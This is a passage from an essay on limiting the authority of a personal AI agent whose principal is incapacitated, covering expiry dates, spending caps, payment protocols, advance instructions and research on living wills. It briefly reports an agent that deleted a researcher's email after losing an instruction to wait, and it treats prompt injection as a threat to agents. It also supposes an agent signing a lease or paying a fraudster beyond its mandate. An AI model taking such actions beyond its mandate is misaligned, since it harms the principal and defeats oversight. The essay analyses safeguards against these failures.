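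In Ramil and colleagues' design, the wallet may also reject a payment that the agent submitted just before the time limit, because the limit applies to when the ledger finalises the payment. Gray and Cheriton's workstations avoid this sort of problem by treating a lease as slightly shorter than it is, to allow for message delays and differences between clocks. Margaret's agent could similarly allow for slower tasks. If changing insurers takes three days, it should not start with less than three days of authority left.

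Some tasks will be unfinished when the agent's authority expires, so the system could allow a short completion period in which the agent may only finish or reverse what it has already begun. The bank or vendor would need to keep the list of unfinished tasks, because otherwise the agent could describe almost anything as unfinished work.

Commitments are harder, because they continue after the agent stops. If the agent signs the landlord's one-year lease on the last day of its authority, Margaret may owe rent for a year. A standing payment the agent sets up at the bank will also continue after the agent's credential expires. The landlord sees only emails from Margaret's account, so he cannot tell that the credential behind them has expired. In a US state that follows the third Restatement, he might be able to rely on a promise the agent made after its authority ended.

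A sensible default would bar the agent from making any commitment that outlasts its authority unless Margaret approves it. This rule would have stopped the lease in the third week. It would also stop the agent from renewing a one-year insurance policy, so she would have to list such exceptions while she was well.

### A hard stop or a gradual one

The formula for *L* counts only the harm that an unsupervised agent does. Stopping the agent also does harm, so *h* should be the harm from a day of running minus the harm from a day of not running. For Margaret's rent, *h* is negative because failing to pay is much more dangerous than paying, so a two-week limit on the agent's authority to pay it would make her worse off.

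Suppose, again with assumed figures, that $190 of the $200 daily harm comes from discretionary powers, such as paying new people and signing contracts, and $10 comes from routine bills. Suppose also that leaving the bills unpaid does $100 of harm a day, and that the agent has seven days of authority left when Margaret has her stroke. The expected harm over the six weeks is

- $8,400 with no time limit,
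- $4,900 with a hard stop after seven days,
- $1,750 if the discretionary powers end after seven days and the routine bills continue.

These figures leave out anything useful the agent might have done with its discretionary powers, such as answering the insurer's question. But they show why a single end date for everything is a poor design.

If each permission has its own end date, as in the five-plane design, the agent's authority shrinks gradually without anyone having to judge Margaret's condition. Without a renewal, the agent might lose permission to pay new people after 7 days, to answer routine mail after 14, and to pay her usual bills after 180. Margaret could renew all three with a single tap. The permissions also depend on each other. The agent can't pay the rent from an empty current account, so its permission to sell just enough shares to cover the bills has to last as long as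 its permission to pay them.

Reducing the agent's powers gradually also lowers the cost of forgetting to renew them. If an accidental lapse costs Margaret $20 instead of $100, because the agent still pays her bills, the best time limit for the discretionary powers falls from about 30 days to about 19. The agent then keeps its most dangerous powers for less time after she falls ill.

*Assured Autonomy* (Dai, Simchi-Levi and colleagues, 2026) recommends a similar approach for automated systems in supply chains, hospitals and power grids. When a warning measure crosses a threshold, the system restricts the actions it may take. If the problem persists, it switches to a cautious policy, and if the risk stays high, it needs a person's authorisation before it commits to anything. This last stage assumes that a person is available. With Margaret in hospital and nobody else entitled to act, an agent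 that waited for authorisation would in effect stop.

Even the safest powers therefore need an expiry date. The bank account of the woman in Michigan kept paying her bills after she died, until the money ran out. A 180-day limit would have stopped the payments within about six months, and someone would probably have come to her door about the unpaid bills years earlier. Sending a warning to her chosen contact before the payments stopped would have been even better.

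The early stages should be easy to reverse. The *Agent Status Protocol (ASP)* specification has the server first mark a silent agent as unreachable, recommends waiting 24 hours before treating it as offline, and restores an unreachable agent as soon as it sends any message. A traveller who comes home to a partly restricted agent should get it back just as easily. Margaret, in her seventh week, should not be able to restore hers so easily if the system already has a record of the stroke.

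A hard stop is still the better choice when a thief may have the credential or the agent is already misbehaving. It may also be the only choice when a service cannot grant one power without another. If Margaret's mail provider offers only full access or none, an agent that can answer routine emails can also open a password-reset email from her bank, so its access to her mail should end as early as its power to pay strangers.

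## Spending caps and limits on what the agent may do

A spending cap limits how much money an unsupervised agent can spend. An end date limits only how long the agent can act, so an agent with a week of authority left can still empty a bank account in an afternoon. Both limits work even if nobody notices that the principal is incapacitated.

### How much each kind of cap allows

A cap can apply to each payment, to each day or month, or to everything the agent spends under one grant of authority. A cap of $300 per payment would stop Margaret's agent from sending the supposed nephew $10,000 at once, but not from sending it in 34 smaller payments. A cap of $300 a day slows the spending but still allows $12,600 over her six weeks in hospital, and more if she is ill for longer. Under a total cap of $2,000, the agent can spend no more than that, however long she is incapacitated.

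Let *P* be the cap per period, *N* the number of periods in which the agent can still act, and *B* the total cap. The most the agent can spend is

the smaller of *B* and *P* × *N*.

The loss has a ceiling only if there is a total cap, or a periodic cap with an end date. Without an end date, a periodic cap keeps renewing, so the loss can grow indefinitely. A per-payment cap combined with a maximum number of payments also limits the loss, because together they set a total cap.

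*N* is the number of periods that include at least one day of the incapacity. If Margaret fell ill on 31 January and came home six weeks later, a cap of $1,000 per calendar month would have allowed the agent to spend $3,000, because she would have been away in January, February and March. A cap of $1,000 in any 30 consecutive days would have allowed $2,000.

Renewing the agent's authority must also not reset a total cap. If each renewal restores the full $2,000, the cap is periodic. That does no harm while Margaret is in hospital, because she can't renew anything, but in the seventh week she can, and the agent could then spend another $2,000.

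### Who has to enforce the cap

A cap written only in the agent's instructions works only if the agent follows them. As Dai and colleagues write, "prompts are not enforceable constraints". The OpenClaw agent that deleted a researcher's email had been told to wait, but it apparently lost that instruction when the software compressed its memory. An instruction never to spend more than $2,000 could be lost the same way. A bank, wallet or payment network can refuse a payment over the cap even if the agent has lost the instruction.

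Google's Agent Payments Protocol, an open standard for purchases by AI agents, follows this principle. The *Agent Payments Protocol Documentation* assumes that nobody can yet prevent prompt injection, in which an attacker plants instructions in text that an agent reads. It therefore requires developers to treat every agent as a potential attacker and to check payments with ordinary rule-following code instead of a language model.

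*Harnessing Embodied Agents* (Qin, Luan and colleagues, 2026) tested a separate layer of software between a simulated robot's planner and its actions. Over 1,000 randomised trials, the layer intercepted 96.2 percent of unauthorised actions. Other designs that checked actions beforehand did equally well, so the result supports outside checks in general more than this particular design. The layer helped more when conditions changed in the middle of a task. Unsafe actions then continued in 22.2 percent of cases, compared with 100 percent without it. A spending cap should be easier to enforce than a rule about safe movement, because a bank only has to add up payments.

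A bank can check a per-payment cap by looking at one payment, but checking a total cap requires a reliable record of all the earlier ones. Farigate, whose software checks AP2 payment permissions, says in its documentation that the software records total budgets but does not yet enforce them. Someone who signed a $2,000 budget could reasonably think it was in force when nothing was checking it.

Simultaneous payments can also get past a total cap. Suppose the agent has spent $1,800 of its $2,000 cap and submits two payments of $150 at the same moment. If the bank checks each against the $1,800 already spent, it approves both, and the total reaches $2,100. The rules of Open Finance UAE prevent this by counting pending payments toward the total, so the second payment fails.

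A cap also covers only the money that passes through whoever enforces it. Margaret's bank cannot count what her agent spends on another bank's card, so if each bank sets a $2,000 cap, the agent can spend $4,000 in total.

### Limits in current payment schemes

AP2 has a mode for purchases with no human present. Margaret would approve a set of limits on a screen that no language model controls, producing a signed permission called an open mandate. The agent later signs a second, closed mandate for one specific purchase and presents both. Under AP2's *Agentic Payment Protocol (v0.2)*, the merchant checks the limits on what the agent may buy. The provider of the payment credentials checks the limits on payment, as does the payment network if one is involved.

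AP2's *Payment Mandate* page defines limits on the size of each payment, how often the agent may pay, the total budget, the payees and the dates. Its sample values, if combined, would allow 12 monthly payments of up to $100.50, or $1,206 in total, but the sample budget would stop them at $1,000. The page defines the per-payment maximum as a whole number of cents, but its example is 100.50, which looks like dollars. Software that confused the two units would set the cap a hundred times too high or too low.

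Enforcing the total budget depends heavily on the agent's side, which is a weakness because AP2 treats the agent as a potential attacker. To prevent an agent from using one permission for several purchases at once, AP2 requires it to wait for a rejection before it tries again. Payment processors and networks may refuse overlapping attempts, but they don't have to. AP2 does suggest putting the agent's signing key behind fixed code that checks each purchase first.

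The UK has a comparable arrangement for bank transfers, called variable recurring payments (VRPs). Open Banking UK, which maintains the standard, describes a VRP as a series of payments that a customer authorises through one long-lived consent, without approving each one. Payment companies use these consents, and an AI agent's vendor could presumably send the agent's payments through one. *VRP consent*, a guide from the payment provider Modulr, lists start and end dates, limits on individual payments and limits per period. Modulr's *Creating a cVRP Consent* gives an example for paying merchants, with limits of £250 per payment and £1,000 per period.

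| | AP2, version 0.2 | UK variable recurring payments |
|---|---|---|
| Each payment | Maximum, with an optional minimum | Maximum |
| Each period | Frequency of payments, such as monthly | Maximum amount |
| Total | Budget, with an optional maximum number of payments | Periodic limit combined with an end date |
| End date | Optional; AP2 recommends the shortest workable time | The consent can set one |
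| Recipient | A list of allowed payees | A fixed account for transfers between the customer's own accounts; a provider may name other recipients later if its contract with the bank allows |
| Who can raise the limits | The user, by approving a new mandate | The customer, by authorising a new consent |
| Who can end it early | The user, if the vendor offers a way to manage mandates | The customer, through the provider or the bank; the bank, if it suspects fraud |

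Under the UK rules, a provider can update an old consent to a new technical format, but Open Banking UK's *Domestic VRP consents* page tells banks to reject any update that alters the amounts, dates or limits. Protection is weaker for payments to other people. Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments API Profile* lets a provider that has a suitable contract with the bank leave the limits out of the consent and supply them with each payment. Limits supplied this way give little protection to a customer in a coma.

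Two other UK rules make sense for healthy customers but work badly for incapacitated ones. The access credential must last as long as the consent, and under Open Banking UK's *Variable Recurring Payments / Sweeping FAQs*, banks should not withdraw it merely because no payments have gone through for a while. The provider is responsible for managing dormant consents. The standard also excludes accounts where more than one person must authorise a payment, so someone who has protected her savings by requiring her daughter's approval cannot make variable recurring payments from that account.

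Card companies are working on something similar. EMVCo, which writes the technical specifications for chip cards, has released a draft framework for card payments by agents. PYMNTS's *EMVCo Framework Targets Consumer Intent in Agentic Payments* (2026) reports that it would let the parties to a payment see what the consumer authorised. A card issuer could then refuse a purchase outside the consumer's limits, but those limits have no effect unless someone acts on the information. *Ant International, Visa, Mastercard work to make agentic protocols interoperable* (McConvey, 2026) describes efforts to connect the companies' separate schemes. This could eventually help enforce caps on total spending, because a cap in one scheme cannot count purchases in another unless the schemes share their totals.

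Both AP2 and the UK scheme leave the power to raise a limit with the person whose judgement may be impaired. While she is well, Margaret could choose to have a lower cap apply at once and a higher one only after a week, with notice to somebody she trusts.

### What a money cap misses

The landlord's new lease costs nothing on the day the agent accepts it, so no cap on payments would block it, even though it commits Margaret to 12 payments of $1,650, or $19,800. A better cap would count the full unavoidable cost of a promise when the agent makes it. A $2,000 cap of this kind would block this lease but allow one that let her leave after a month.

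AP2 allows developers to add new kinds of limit, so they could add this one. Whoever checks a mandate must reject it if it contains a limit they do not recognise. That is safer than ignoring the limit, but until merchants adopted the new limit, they would refuse some purchases Margaret wanted.

Other harmful acts are hard to put a dollar figure on. Cancelling Margaret's insurance would save money, but she would be uninsured if the flat flooded. Selling her whole $60,000 portfolio after a market fall wouldn't count as spending, because the proceeds would still be hers. The agent could also delete her photographs, insult her sister, send her diagnosis to the landlord or turn down a place in a rehabilitation clinic, all without paying anyone. Dai and colleagues treat the range of actions open to a system and its power to make commitments as separate dimensions of autonomy, and limiting one does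 not limit the other.

Sub-agents complicate caps in a way that they don't complicate end dates. Five sub-agents can share their parent's end date without extending it, but if each inherits a $2,000 cap, together they can spend $10,000. Their budgets and whatever the parent has already spent must add up to no more than the parent's cap:

*s* + *b*₁ + *b*₂ + … + *b*ₙ ≤ *B*,

where *s* is the parent's spending so far and each *b* is one sub-agent's budget. It is simpler to make every agent draw on one running total at the bank. AP2 leaves delegation between agents outside its current scope. The total also becomes hard to keep if Margaret's agent hires another company's agent, which spends through its own account and sends her a bill. Reid and colleagues warn more generally that interactions between agents can produce failures that no single organisation's controls can reach.

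### Limits by action, recipient and reversibility

The obvious remedy is to limit what the agent may do as well as what it may spend. Margaret could let her agent pay bills, answer routine letters and sell shares to cover a shortfall, but not borrow, sign contracts, cancel insurance or make decisions about her health. Each service provider would have to enforce these limits by giving the agent a credential that doesn't permit the forbidden actions. A broker, for example, could let the agent sell only enough shares to cover the shortfall in her current account, and refuse its orders to buy.

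A list of allowed recipients would stop the payment to the nephew whatever he wrote. The list should specify each recipient's account as well as their name, because a common fraud is a letter announcing that the landlord has new bank details. The agent must not be able to edit the list. Including a money-transfer service would let the agent pay almost anyone.

Actions that are easy to reverse need fewer limits. The agent can archive an email instead of deleting it, or draft a reply instead of sending it. But whether Margaret can reverse an action depends on how long she is away. If her mail service keeps deleted messages for 30 days, she would normally have time to recover one deleted by mistake, but after six weeks in hospital some would be permanently lost. A designer should therefore treat an action as permanent if a plausible incapacity would last longer than the time allowed for undoing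 it.

Some physical actions cannot be undone. Qin and colleagues give the examples of a dropped object and a collision, and argue that a robot needs planned ways to recover as well as permission checks. The robots in their simulation recovered in 90.7 percent of cases, but a household robot that dropped a hot pan on Margaret could not undo her injury.

### Delays

A delay turns an action that nobody can reverse into one that somebody can still cancel. The bank might hold any payment over $1,000 for 48 hours and tell Margaret about it. Let *q* be the chance that she would object to the payment if able, as before, *H* the harm it would do, and *u* the chance that somebody entitled to object to an unwanted payment does so in time. If *d* is the cost of making a wanted payment wait, the delay is worth having when

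*q* × *u* × *H* > (1 − *q*) × *d*.

For the nephew's $10,000, *q* is 50 percent. Suppose a healthy Margaret would read the notice and respond in time in 80 percent of cases, and the wait would cost a real nephew $50. The delay then prevents $4,000 of expected harm at an expected cost of $25. While Margaret is unconscious and nobody else receives the notice, *u* is zero, so the delay prevents no harm and the money still leaves two days later.

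A longer delay would help only if it outlasted her illness, and no one knows in advance how long she will be ill. It works better to send the notice to someone else with the power to object, or to have the bank cancel a large payment to a new recipient unless someone confirms it. Choosing who receives the notice is part of the wider question of who takes over supervision. Rent should still go through without confirmation. As with check-ins, the notice must bypass the agent.

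Current schemes offer little support for delaying payments. An AP2 payment goes out immediately unless it carries a date. The user can forbid payments before a set date, such as 1 May, but none of the protocol's standard limits requires a waiting period, such as 48 hours, after the agent requests a payment. In the UK scheme, revoking a consent stops only future payment orders, so a customer who wants time to object to an order the agent has just sent needs a separate delay.

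### When a cap blocks the rent

A cap can also cause the opposite error, by stopping a payment the principal badly needs. If Margaret set a limit of $1,600 for rent and later agreed to pay $1,650, the bank would reject the whole payment. It might also block a payment for a carer she needed before she could leave hospital, because the care agency was not on her list of recipients. In AP2, a merchant or payment provider that cannot confirm a limit may ask the user to come back and approve the purchase directly. This is a sensible safeguard when someone is buying shoes, but it amounts to refusing payment for an unconscious patient's care, because the patient cannot respond.

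A general emergency exception would be easy to abuse, because the supposed nephew could call his request an emergency. A narrower exception might allow up to $2,500 for care, paid only to a hospital or a registered care provider. The agent then could not immediately reimburse even a neighbour who really had bought Margaret's medicines, but the neighbour could claim the money back later.

Ordinary essentials are easier to protect, because Margaret knows most of them in advance. Suppose her $1,500 rent falls due twice during the six weeks, and utilities and insurance cost another $400, for a total of $3,400. She could set a single cap of $5,000, or split it into $4,000 for named essential payees and $1,000 for everything else.

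| What happens in the six weeks | One cap of $5,000 | $4,000 for essentials and $1,000 for the rest |
|---|---|---|
| Nothing unusual | The agent pays all the essentials | The agent pays all the essentials |
| The agent wastes as much as it can on the second day | She loses $5,000 and both rent payments fail | She loses $1,000 and the agent pays all the essentials |
| A burst pipe requires a $1,200 plumber | The agent pays the plumber and the essentials | The bank refuses the plumber, though $600 for essentials goes unused |

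The reserved budget is much better in the worst case and somewhat worse when an unexpected need arises. It seems the better default, because a wasted $5,000 and two missed rent payments would do far more damage than a wait for a plumber. Money from the general budget could top up the essential one, but not the other way round.

A fixed $4,000 would run out if Margaret were ill for six months. For essentials, a periodic cap with an end date suits her better, such as $2,000 in any 30 days for 180 days. That allows up to $12,000, but only for payments to her landlord, her insurer and the utility companies, where a mistake would most likely leave her with a credit on a bill. AP2's standard limits do not include a maximum amount per period, but Margaret could get a similar result by approving a separate mandate for each payee. The landlord's mandate might allow six monthly payments of up to $1,600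 each. AP2's first version supports cards, and its developers planned to add bank transfers later, so a landlord who takes only transfers might have to wait.

An agent with permission to pay the rent may still not have enough money to pay it. If the general budget and the rent come out of the same current account, $1,000 of foolish purchases can leave too little for the landlord, even though the rent payment is within its cap. The agent can sell shares to make up the difference only if its permission to sell has not run out and the shares are still worth something. Margaret could avoid the problem by keeping two months' rent in a separate account that can pay only her landlord.

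## Instructions given in advance

A spending cap limits what the agent can lose, but while Margaret is in hospital, the agent's only guidance about her wishes is what she gave it beforehand. An advance instruction is a direction that a principal gives while capable, to apply during later incapacity. Medicine has relied on such instructions for decades through living wills, in which people set out the treatment they would accept or refuse if they could no longer decide. Researchers have studied living wills far more closely than any instructions for AI agents, and the results are mostly discouraging.

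### Rules, values and self-binding

A fixed rule pairs a condition with an action, such as "pay the rent on the first of the month, up to $1,600". A statement of values describes what the principal cares about, and the agent has to work out what to do. Margaret might write that she would rather lose money than her home, and that she wants to live near her friends.

In a Ulysses contract, a person arranges in advance for their own later orders to be ignored. In the *Odyssey*, Odysseus wants to hear the Sirens, whose song lures sailors to their deaths, so he has his crew tie him to the mast and tells them to ignore him if he begs for release. Psychiatrists use the term for arrangements in which, for example, a person with bipolar disorder asks in advance for treatment they expect to refuse during a manic episode. Margaret's version might read, "For six months after a stroke, don't send a new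 person more than $1,000 on my word alone, even if I insist." Her bank would have to enforce it, because a commitment she could delete from a settings page would not bind her.

In the fourth week, the city finds cracks in a supporting wall and closes Margaret's building, which nobody had foreseen. Tenants have ten days to remove their belongings and register for temporary housing.

| Event | Fixed rules | Statement of values | Ulysses contract |
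|---|---|---|---|
| The rent falls due | Pay it | Pay it, to protect her home | Not relevant |
| The landlord offers a new lease | No guidance, unless she wrote a rule about leases | Try to keep the flat, perhaps by asking for more time | Not relevant |
| The supposed nephew writes | Refuse, if he is not on her list of payees | Unclear, since she may value helping family | Not relevant, because she has given no order |
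| Margaret orders the $10,000 payment | Obey, if the rule is to follow her orders | Unclear | Hold the payment |
| The city closes the building | Keep paying the rent | Register her for housing nearby and save her belongings | Not relevant |

The rent rule requires the agent to pay $1,500 for a flat that nobody may enter, while the principal's furniture stays inside. Her statement of values is much more useful here, but an agent could also take it as a reason to lease another flat near her friends.

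### Why living wills disappoint

Fagerlin and Schneider (2004), in *Enough*, argue that living wills have failed as public policy in the United States, though they would still recommend living wills to some patients with a clear diagnosis and firm wishes. They identify five conditions a living will must meet to work. The table compares their evidence with the likely position of an AI agent.

| Condition | Evidence from living wills | For an AI agent |
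|---|---|---|
| People write one | About 18 percent of Americans had one | Easier, because a vendor can ask during setup |
| They know what they will want | Across 11 studies, 71 percent of preferences about life-sustaining treatment stayed the same | No easier |
| They can put it into words | Early forms were too vague, and later ones asked more than people could understand | Somewhat easier, because an agent can ask follow-up questions |
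| It reaches whoever decides | Of 182 hospital charts for patients with living wills, 16 percent contained the document | Much easier, because the agent can store it |
| That person understands and follows it | In a randomised trial, relatives who had the document predicted the patient's choices no better than relatives without it | Uncertain |

The second condition is the hardest to fix, because people's answers depend on how the question is worded. In one study that Fagerlin and Schneider cite, 201 older people considered the same treatment under different descriptions. Only 12 percent wanted it when the description was negative, compared with 30 percent when it was positive, and 77 percent of the participants changed their minds at least once. The wording of a vendor's setup screen could influence Margaret's instructions in the same way.

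Emergency doctors who had never met the patient predicted the patient's wishes more accurately with a living will than without one, but a living will did not make family doctors more accurate. A document may help most when the reader knows nothing else about the person. The result is encouraging for a newly installed AI agent, which is in much the same position as the emergency doctors. An agent that has read Margaret's mail for years may be more like the family doctors.

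Better communication did not solve the problem either. *A controlled trial to improve care for seriously ill hospitalized patients* (Connors, Dawson and colleagues, 1995) describes the SUPPORT trial, in which researchers first observed 4,301 patients at five American teaching hospitals. Only 47 percent of doctors knew when their patients wanted to avoid cardiopulmonary resuscitation (CPR), the attempt to restart a stopped heart. The researchers then randomly assigned groups of doctors, with 4,804 patients between them, to usual care or to extra help. The extra help included estimates of each patient's chances and a trained nurse who talked repeatedly with the patient, family and staff about what the patient wanted.

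The extra help changed almost nothing. In the group that received it, 40 percent of patients discussed CPR preferences, compared with 37 percent in the other group. Doctors were not clearly better at knowing which patients wanted to avoid resuscitation, and patients did not spend less time in intensive care or have less pain. *Ineffectiveness of the SUPPORT Intervention* lists possible reasons, including that doctors too readily ignored the nurses and that the approach relied too much on improving individual decisions. The result is also a warning for agent designers, because information about a person's wishes can reach the decision-maker without changing the decision.

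More favourable evidence comes from *Advance directives and outcomes of surrogate decision making before death* (2010), which used survey answers about 3,746 Americans who had died aged 60 or over. About 30 percent had needed a medical decision made when they could no longer make it themselves, and two-thirds of those had left an advance directive, which can be a living will or a document appointing a decision-maker. I.M. Matters (2010) reports that 97.1 percent of those who had asked for comfort care in a living will received it, and 83 percent of those who had asked for limited care received that. But only 7.1 percent of the people who hadn't asked for all possible care got it, so many of these patients might have received limited care without a living will. Living wills that ask for something unusual are a better test, but only ten people had asked for all possible care, and five of them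 did not get it.

### From documents to conversations

Many doctors now prefer advance care planning. *Advance care planning and advance directives* (Sedini, Biotto and colleagues, 2021) describes this as a series of conversations that may or may not produce a document. The evidence for such planning is also weak. *What's Wrong With Advance Care Planning?* (Morrison, Meier and Arnold, 2021) cites five large randomised trials with 15,152 participants in total. None found a meaningful difference in patients' quality of life, their use of health care, or how well their care matched their goals.

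Morrison and colleagues explain this by listing eight steps that planning depends on, from patients knowing their own values to hospitals providing the care they chose. If each step worked 90 percent of the time, independently of the others, all eight would work only 43 percent of the time. They would rather have people name a trusted decision-maker, who then gets help when a real decision arises. They also warn that a document can replace a conversation that is still possible, as happened in overwhelmed hospitals during the COVID-19 pandemic.

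Montgomery, Hickman and colleagues defend planning in *Response to Morrison, Advance Directives/Care Planning*, a reply to an earlier editorial by Morrison. They accept much of the evidence and are as disappointed by it as he is, but do not think it shows that planning is wrong. According to UCSF's *Dr. Sudore and ACP Trialist Group published a Response in JAMA Viewpoint*, people in the field agree that planning should prepare patients and carers to communicate and make decisions. Planning does seem to help with that. In the randomised trial *Advance care planning for the severely ill in the hospital*, patients who received planning scored 13.5 on a measure of conflict about their decisions, compared with 36.3 for the others. The lower score means that they felt surer of their decisions, but it does not show whether anyone later followed their wishes.

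An AI agent could easily keep such a conversation going. Whenever Margaret overrules it, it could ask whether she would want the same thing if she were in hospital, and add her answer to her instructions. After a year it would have far more guidance than her single page contains. But from the day of the stroke it can no longer ask her and has to start guessing.

### How well anyone can predict another person's choices

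Relatives who decide for an incapacitated patient also have to guess what the patient would want. In *How Should Treatment Decisions Be Made for Incapacitated Patients, and Why?*, Shalowitz, Garrett-Mayer and Wendler (2007) summarise their 2006 review of 16 studies, which covered 2,595 pairs of patients and surrogates, the people who would decide for them. Patients chose treatments in hypothetical scenarios, and each surrogate separately predicted the patient's choices. The surrogates were right about 68 percent of the time. Surrogates chosen by the patient were no more accurate than next of kin, and discussing the patient's wishes beforehand did not improve accuracy.

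Later studies found similar results, with more variation. *Advance Care Planning in the Context of Dementia*, a review of studies relevant to dementia, found that surrogates' median accuracy was 71 percent, with a range from 33 to 100. It includes some older studies in which discussion did improve accuracy. *I Wish I Knew* cites evidence that such discussions mainly make surrogates less likely to admit that they don't know. More information about Margaret could similarly make an agent more confident without making it more accurate.

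High agreement may also reveal little about how well the surrogate knows the patient. *The accuracy of surrogate decision makers* asked 200 pairs about hypothetical strokes. When the choice was between a clot-dissolving drug and no treatment, surrogates were right 96 percent of the time. But 97.5 percent of patients wanted the drug, so a surrogate who said yes every time would have done slightly better. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by comparing the observed agreement with the agreement expected by chance. Since 97.5 percent of surrogates also answered yes, chance agreement is 0.975² + 0.025², or about 0.951, and

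*κ* = (0.96 − 0.951) / (1 − 0.951) ≈ 0.18,

where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 no better than chance.

Shalowitz and colleagues used this pattern to make a simple rule, which predicted that a patient would want life-saving treatment if it offered at least a 1 percent chance of being able to reason, remember and communicate. The rule used no information about the individual, yet it was right 78.5 percent of the time, compared with 78.4 percent for surrogates in the same scenarios. In *Surrogate Perspectives on Patient Preference Predictors*, 21 of 26 people who had served as surrogates supported using such a tool, but a common view was that surrogates should determine how decisions are made.

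Language models could make these predictions more personal. *A Personalized Patient Preference Predictor for Substituted Judgments in Healthcare* (Earp, Porsdam Mann and colleagues, 2024) proposes training one on a patient's own writing and past choices. It makes an ethical and technical case for the idea but does not measure how accurate the predictions would be. *Prediction of life-story narrative for end-of-life surrogate's decision-making is inadequate* found that people's life stories were a poor guide to their choices about dying, so years of Margaret's email might be a poor guide too.

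### What the ACPAgent study found

Sim, Quek and colleagues built a prototype called ACPAgent for *Words to Describe What I'm Feeling* (2026), to explore whether people might want an AI system to speak for them. They held four workshops in Singapore with 15 people aged 41 to 68, most of whom had experienced serious illness, either their own or that of someone close. Participants first told the system which activities and goals mattered to them, and how much pain and cost they would accept for a longer life. They then worked through five scenarios, from a treatable infection to the last weeks of life with relatives in disagreement. In each, they decided whether they would want CPR before seeing the system's recommendation and reasons. The system used OpenAI's GPT-4o, which is no longer current, and the researchers added each round's answers to the next prompt instead of retraining the model.

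Participants agreed with 65 of the 75 recommendations, or 86.7 percent. In 9 of those cases, however, they had chosen the opposite before reading the system's reasons, so the system had matched only 56 of their original choices, or 74.7 percent. A rule that gave everyone the most common answer in each scenario would have matched 53, although nobody could have known those answers beforehand. With so few people, a difference of three is not good evidence that the system had learned much about individuals.

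The nine reversals could mean that the system helped people think, or that a fluent argument persuaded them. One participant said the system gave her words for what she was feeling, while another complained that it was too agreeable and should have challenged him. Persuasion is less worrying while someone is well and can change their mind again. An incapacitated person can't object to a bad argument, and relatives who read a fluent explanation of what that person "would have wanted" may trust it too much.

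Participants imagined that such a system could, among other things, teach people about planning, draw out their preferences and defend their wishes against relatives. Some wanted a human to approve any decision. One man remembered panicking in his mother's last hours and telling the doctor the opposite of what she had wanted. An agent with a record of her wishes might have caught the mistake. Sim and colleagues favour an advocate that presents a patient's wishes without having the final say. They tested it in single sessions with simplified scenarios, and none of the participants had lost capacity, so the study did not show whether its advice would match what patients want when they are ill.

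### Whose wishes count after a person changes

Even if the agent gets better at predicting Margaret's wishes, it still has to know whether to predict those of her earlier or later self. Suppose that, instead of having a stroke, she develops dementia. While well, she told the agent to put $400 a month into her great-niece's college fund, "whatever I say later". Four years later, she no longer remembers the girl. She tells the agent to stop the payments and spend the money on taxis to a garden centre, where she happily spends her afternoons.

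The philosopher Ronald Dworkin would favour the earlier instruction. In *Life's Dominion* (1993), he distinguished experiential interests, such as pleasure and freedom from pain, from critical interests, which concern whether a person's life as a whole succeeds by their own standards. His main example was Margo, a real woman with Alzheimer's disease who seemed very happy painting and listening to music. Dworkin imagined that she had signed a document while well, refusing treatment for any other life-threatening illness if she developed Alzheimer's. He argued that respect for her autonomy required following it, because the point of autonomy is to let people shape their lives according to their own values. Margo could still enjoy things, but she could no longer form or revise a view of what would make her life a success.

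Rebecca Dresser, a legal scholar, replied in *Dworkin on Dementia* (1995) that this gives too little weight to the present patient. Many people don't plan their lives as a coherent story, and someone signing a directive may know little about what life with dementia will be like. She also questioned whether a person whose memories and concerns have changed so much has to live by the earlier person's choices. On her view, Margo's present enjoyment is a strong reason to treat her.

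Agnieszka Jaworska took a position between them in *Respecting the Margins of Agency* (1999). She argued that many people with dementia can still value things, not merely want them, even if they need help acting on those values. If Margaret cares about the garden centre because she has always loved growing things, her request is more than a passing wish for pleasure.

English law doesn't wholly adopt either side. Under section 4 of the Mental Capacity Act 2005, anyone deciding for a person who lacks capacity must consider that person's past and present wishes, particularly anything they wrote while capable. Under section 25, an advance refusal of treatment is not valid if the person has since done something "clearly inconsistent" with it. The section requires the person to have capacity when formally withdrawing the refusal, but doesn't expressly require capacity for inconsistent behaviour.

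For affordable daily pleasures, Dresser's view seems the better guide. Margaret would lose her afternoons to a plan she no longer remembers, while the college fund could be topped up later. The case for letting her give away her savings against an earlier instruction is weaker, because she could not undo the gift and may need the money for care. An agent could also pay for the taxis, put the rest of the $400 aside, and leave the question of the fund to somebody entitled to decide it, whereas a doctor treating Margo's pneumonia would have no similar compromise.

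The $10,000 payment to the nephew is an easier case. If he is a fraud, it serves neither her lifelong values nor her present happiness, so Dworkin and Dresser would both have reason to hold it until somebody checks whether he is.

Ulysses contracts are easiest to justify when the person is likely to recover. Someone who comes out of a manic episode can judge whether the arrangement helped and cancel it if it didn't. A person with advancing dementia may never be able to do so, and the commitment could frustrate her for the rest of her life. Margaret may well recover from her stroke, so a six-month limit on large gifts seems reasonable. An independent assessor should also be able to lift the limit earlier if her judgement returns sooner.

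### Wills for AI agents

Two recent designs let people write instructions for an AI agent to follow after they die. *WAKE* (2026) proposes an open protocol with three phases.

1. In Vigil, the agent notices a long silence, tries every available channel, and asks a person the owner chose to confirm the death.
2. In Eulogy, it pauses discretionary work, delivers final messages, gives relatives the access the owner allowed them, and keeps essential tasks running for a grace period.
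3. In Rest, it archives its memory, reduces it to a structured summary or deletes it, as the owner chose.

The owner sets all this out in a "WAKE Will", which also lists the memories that nobody should inherit. Pausing discretionary work while essential tasks continue would suit Margaret's six weeks in hospital. But that mode begins only after someone confirms a death, so *WAKE* would leave her agent waiting in the first phase. It would be worse if someone confirmed her death by mistake, because the agent could then send out her farewell messages.

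The *Afterlife Delegation Protocol* is speculative design, a fictional but detailed system built to study how people respond to it. In the first stage, visitors to a working website draft and revise a will for an agent through a long interview with an AI. In the imagined second stage, evidence of the owner's death comes from witnesses, official registries and how long the owner has been silent, and any authenticated sign of life from the owner halts the process. In the third, the agent carries out the will indefinitely on a blockchain, and no relative or court can rewrite it. The researchers have never activated any of these wills.

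People's requests can be surprisingly specific. One participant wanted the agent to keep retouching their photographs after death so that they would never look worse than they had in life. The protocol also lets guardians suspend the process when the owner is incapacitated but alive. This prevents the agent from treating a coma as a death, but it doesn't provide instructions for managing the patient's affairs, such as paying rent.

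Under *WAKE*, the owner's wishes prevail even if the beneficiaries disagree, though the paper acknowledges the danger of a will that nobody can change. Franz Kafka asked his friend Max Brod to burn his manuscripts. A perfectly obedient agent would have done so, but Brod refused, which is why readers have *The Trial*.

### Literal rules or discretion

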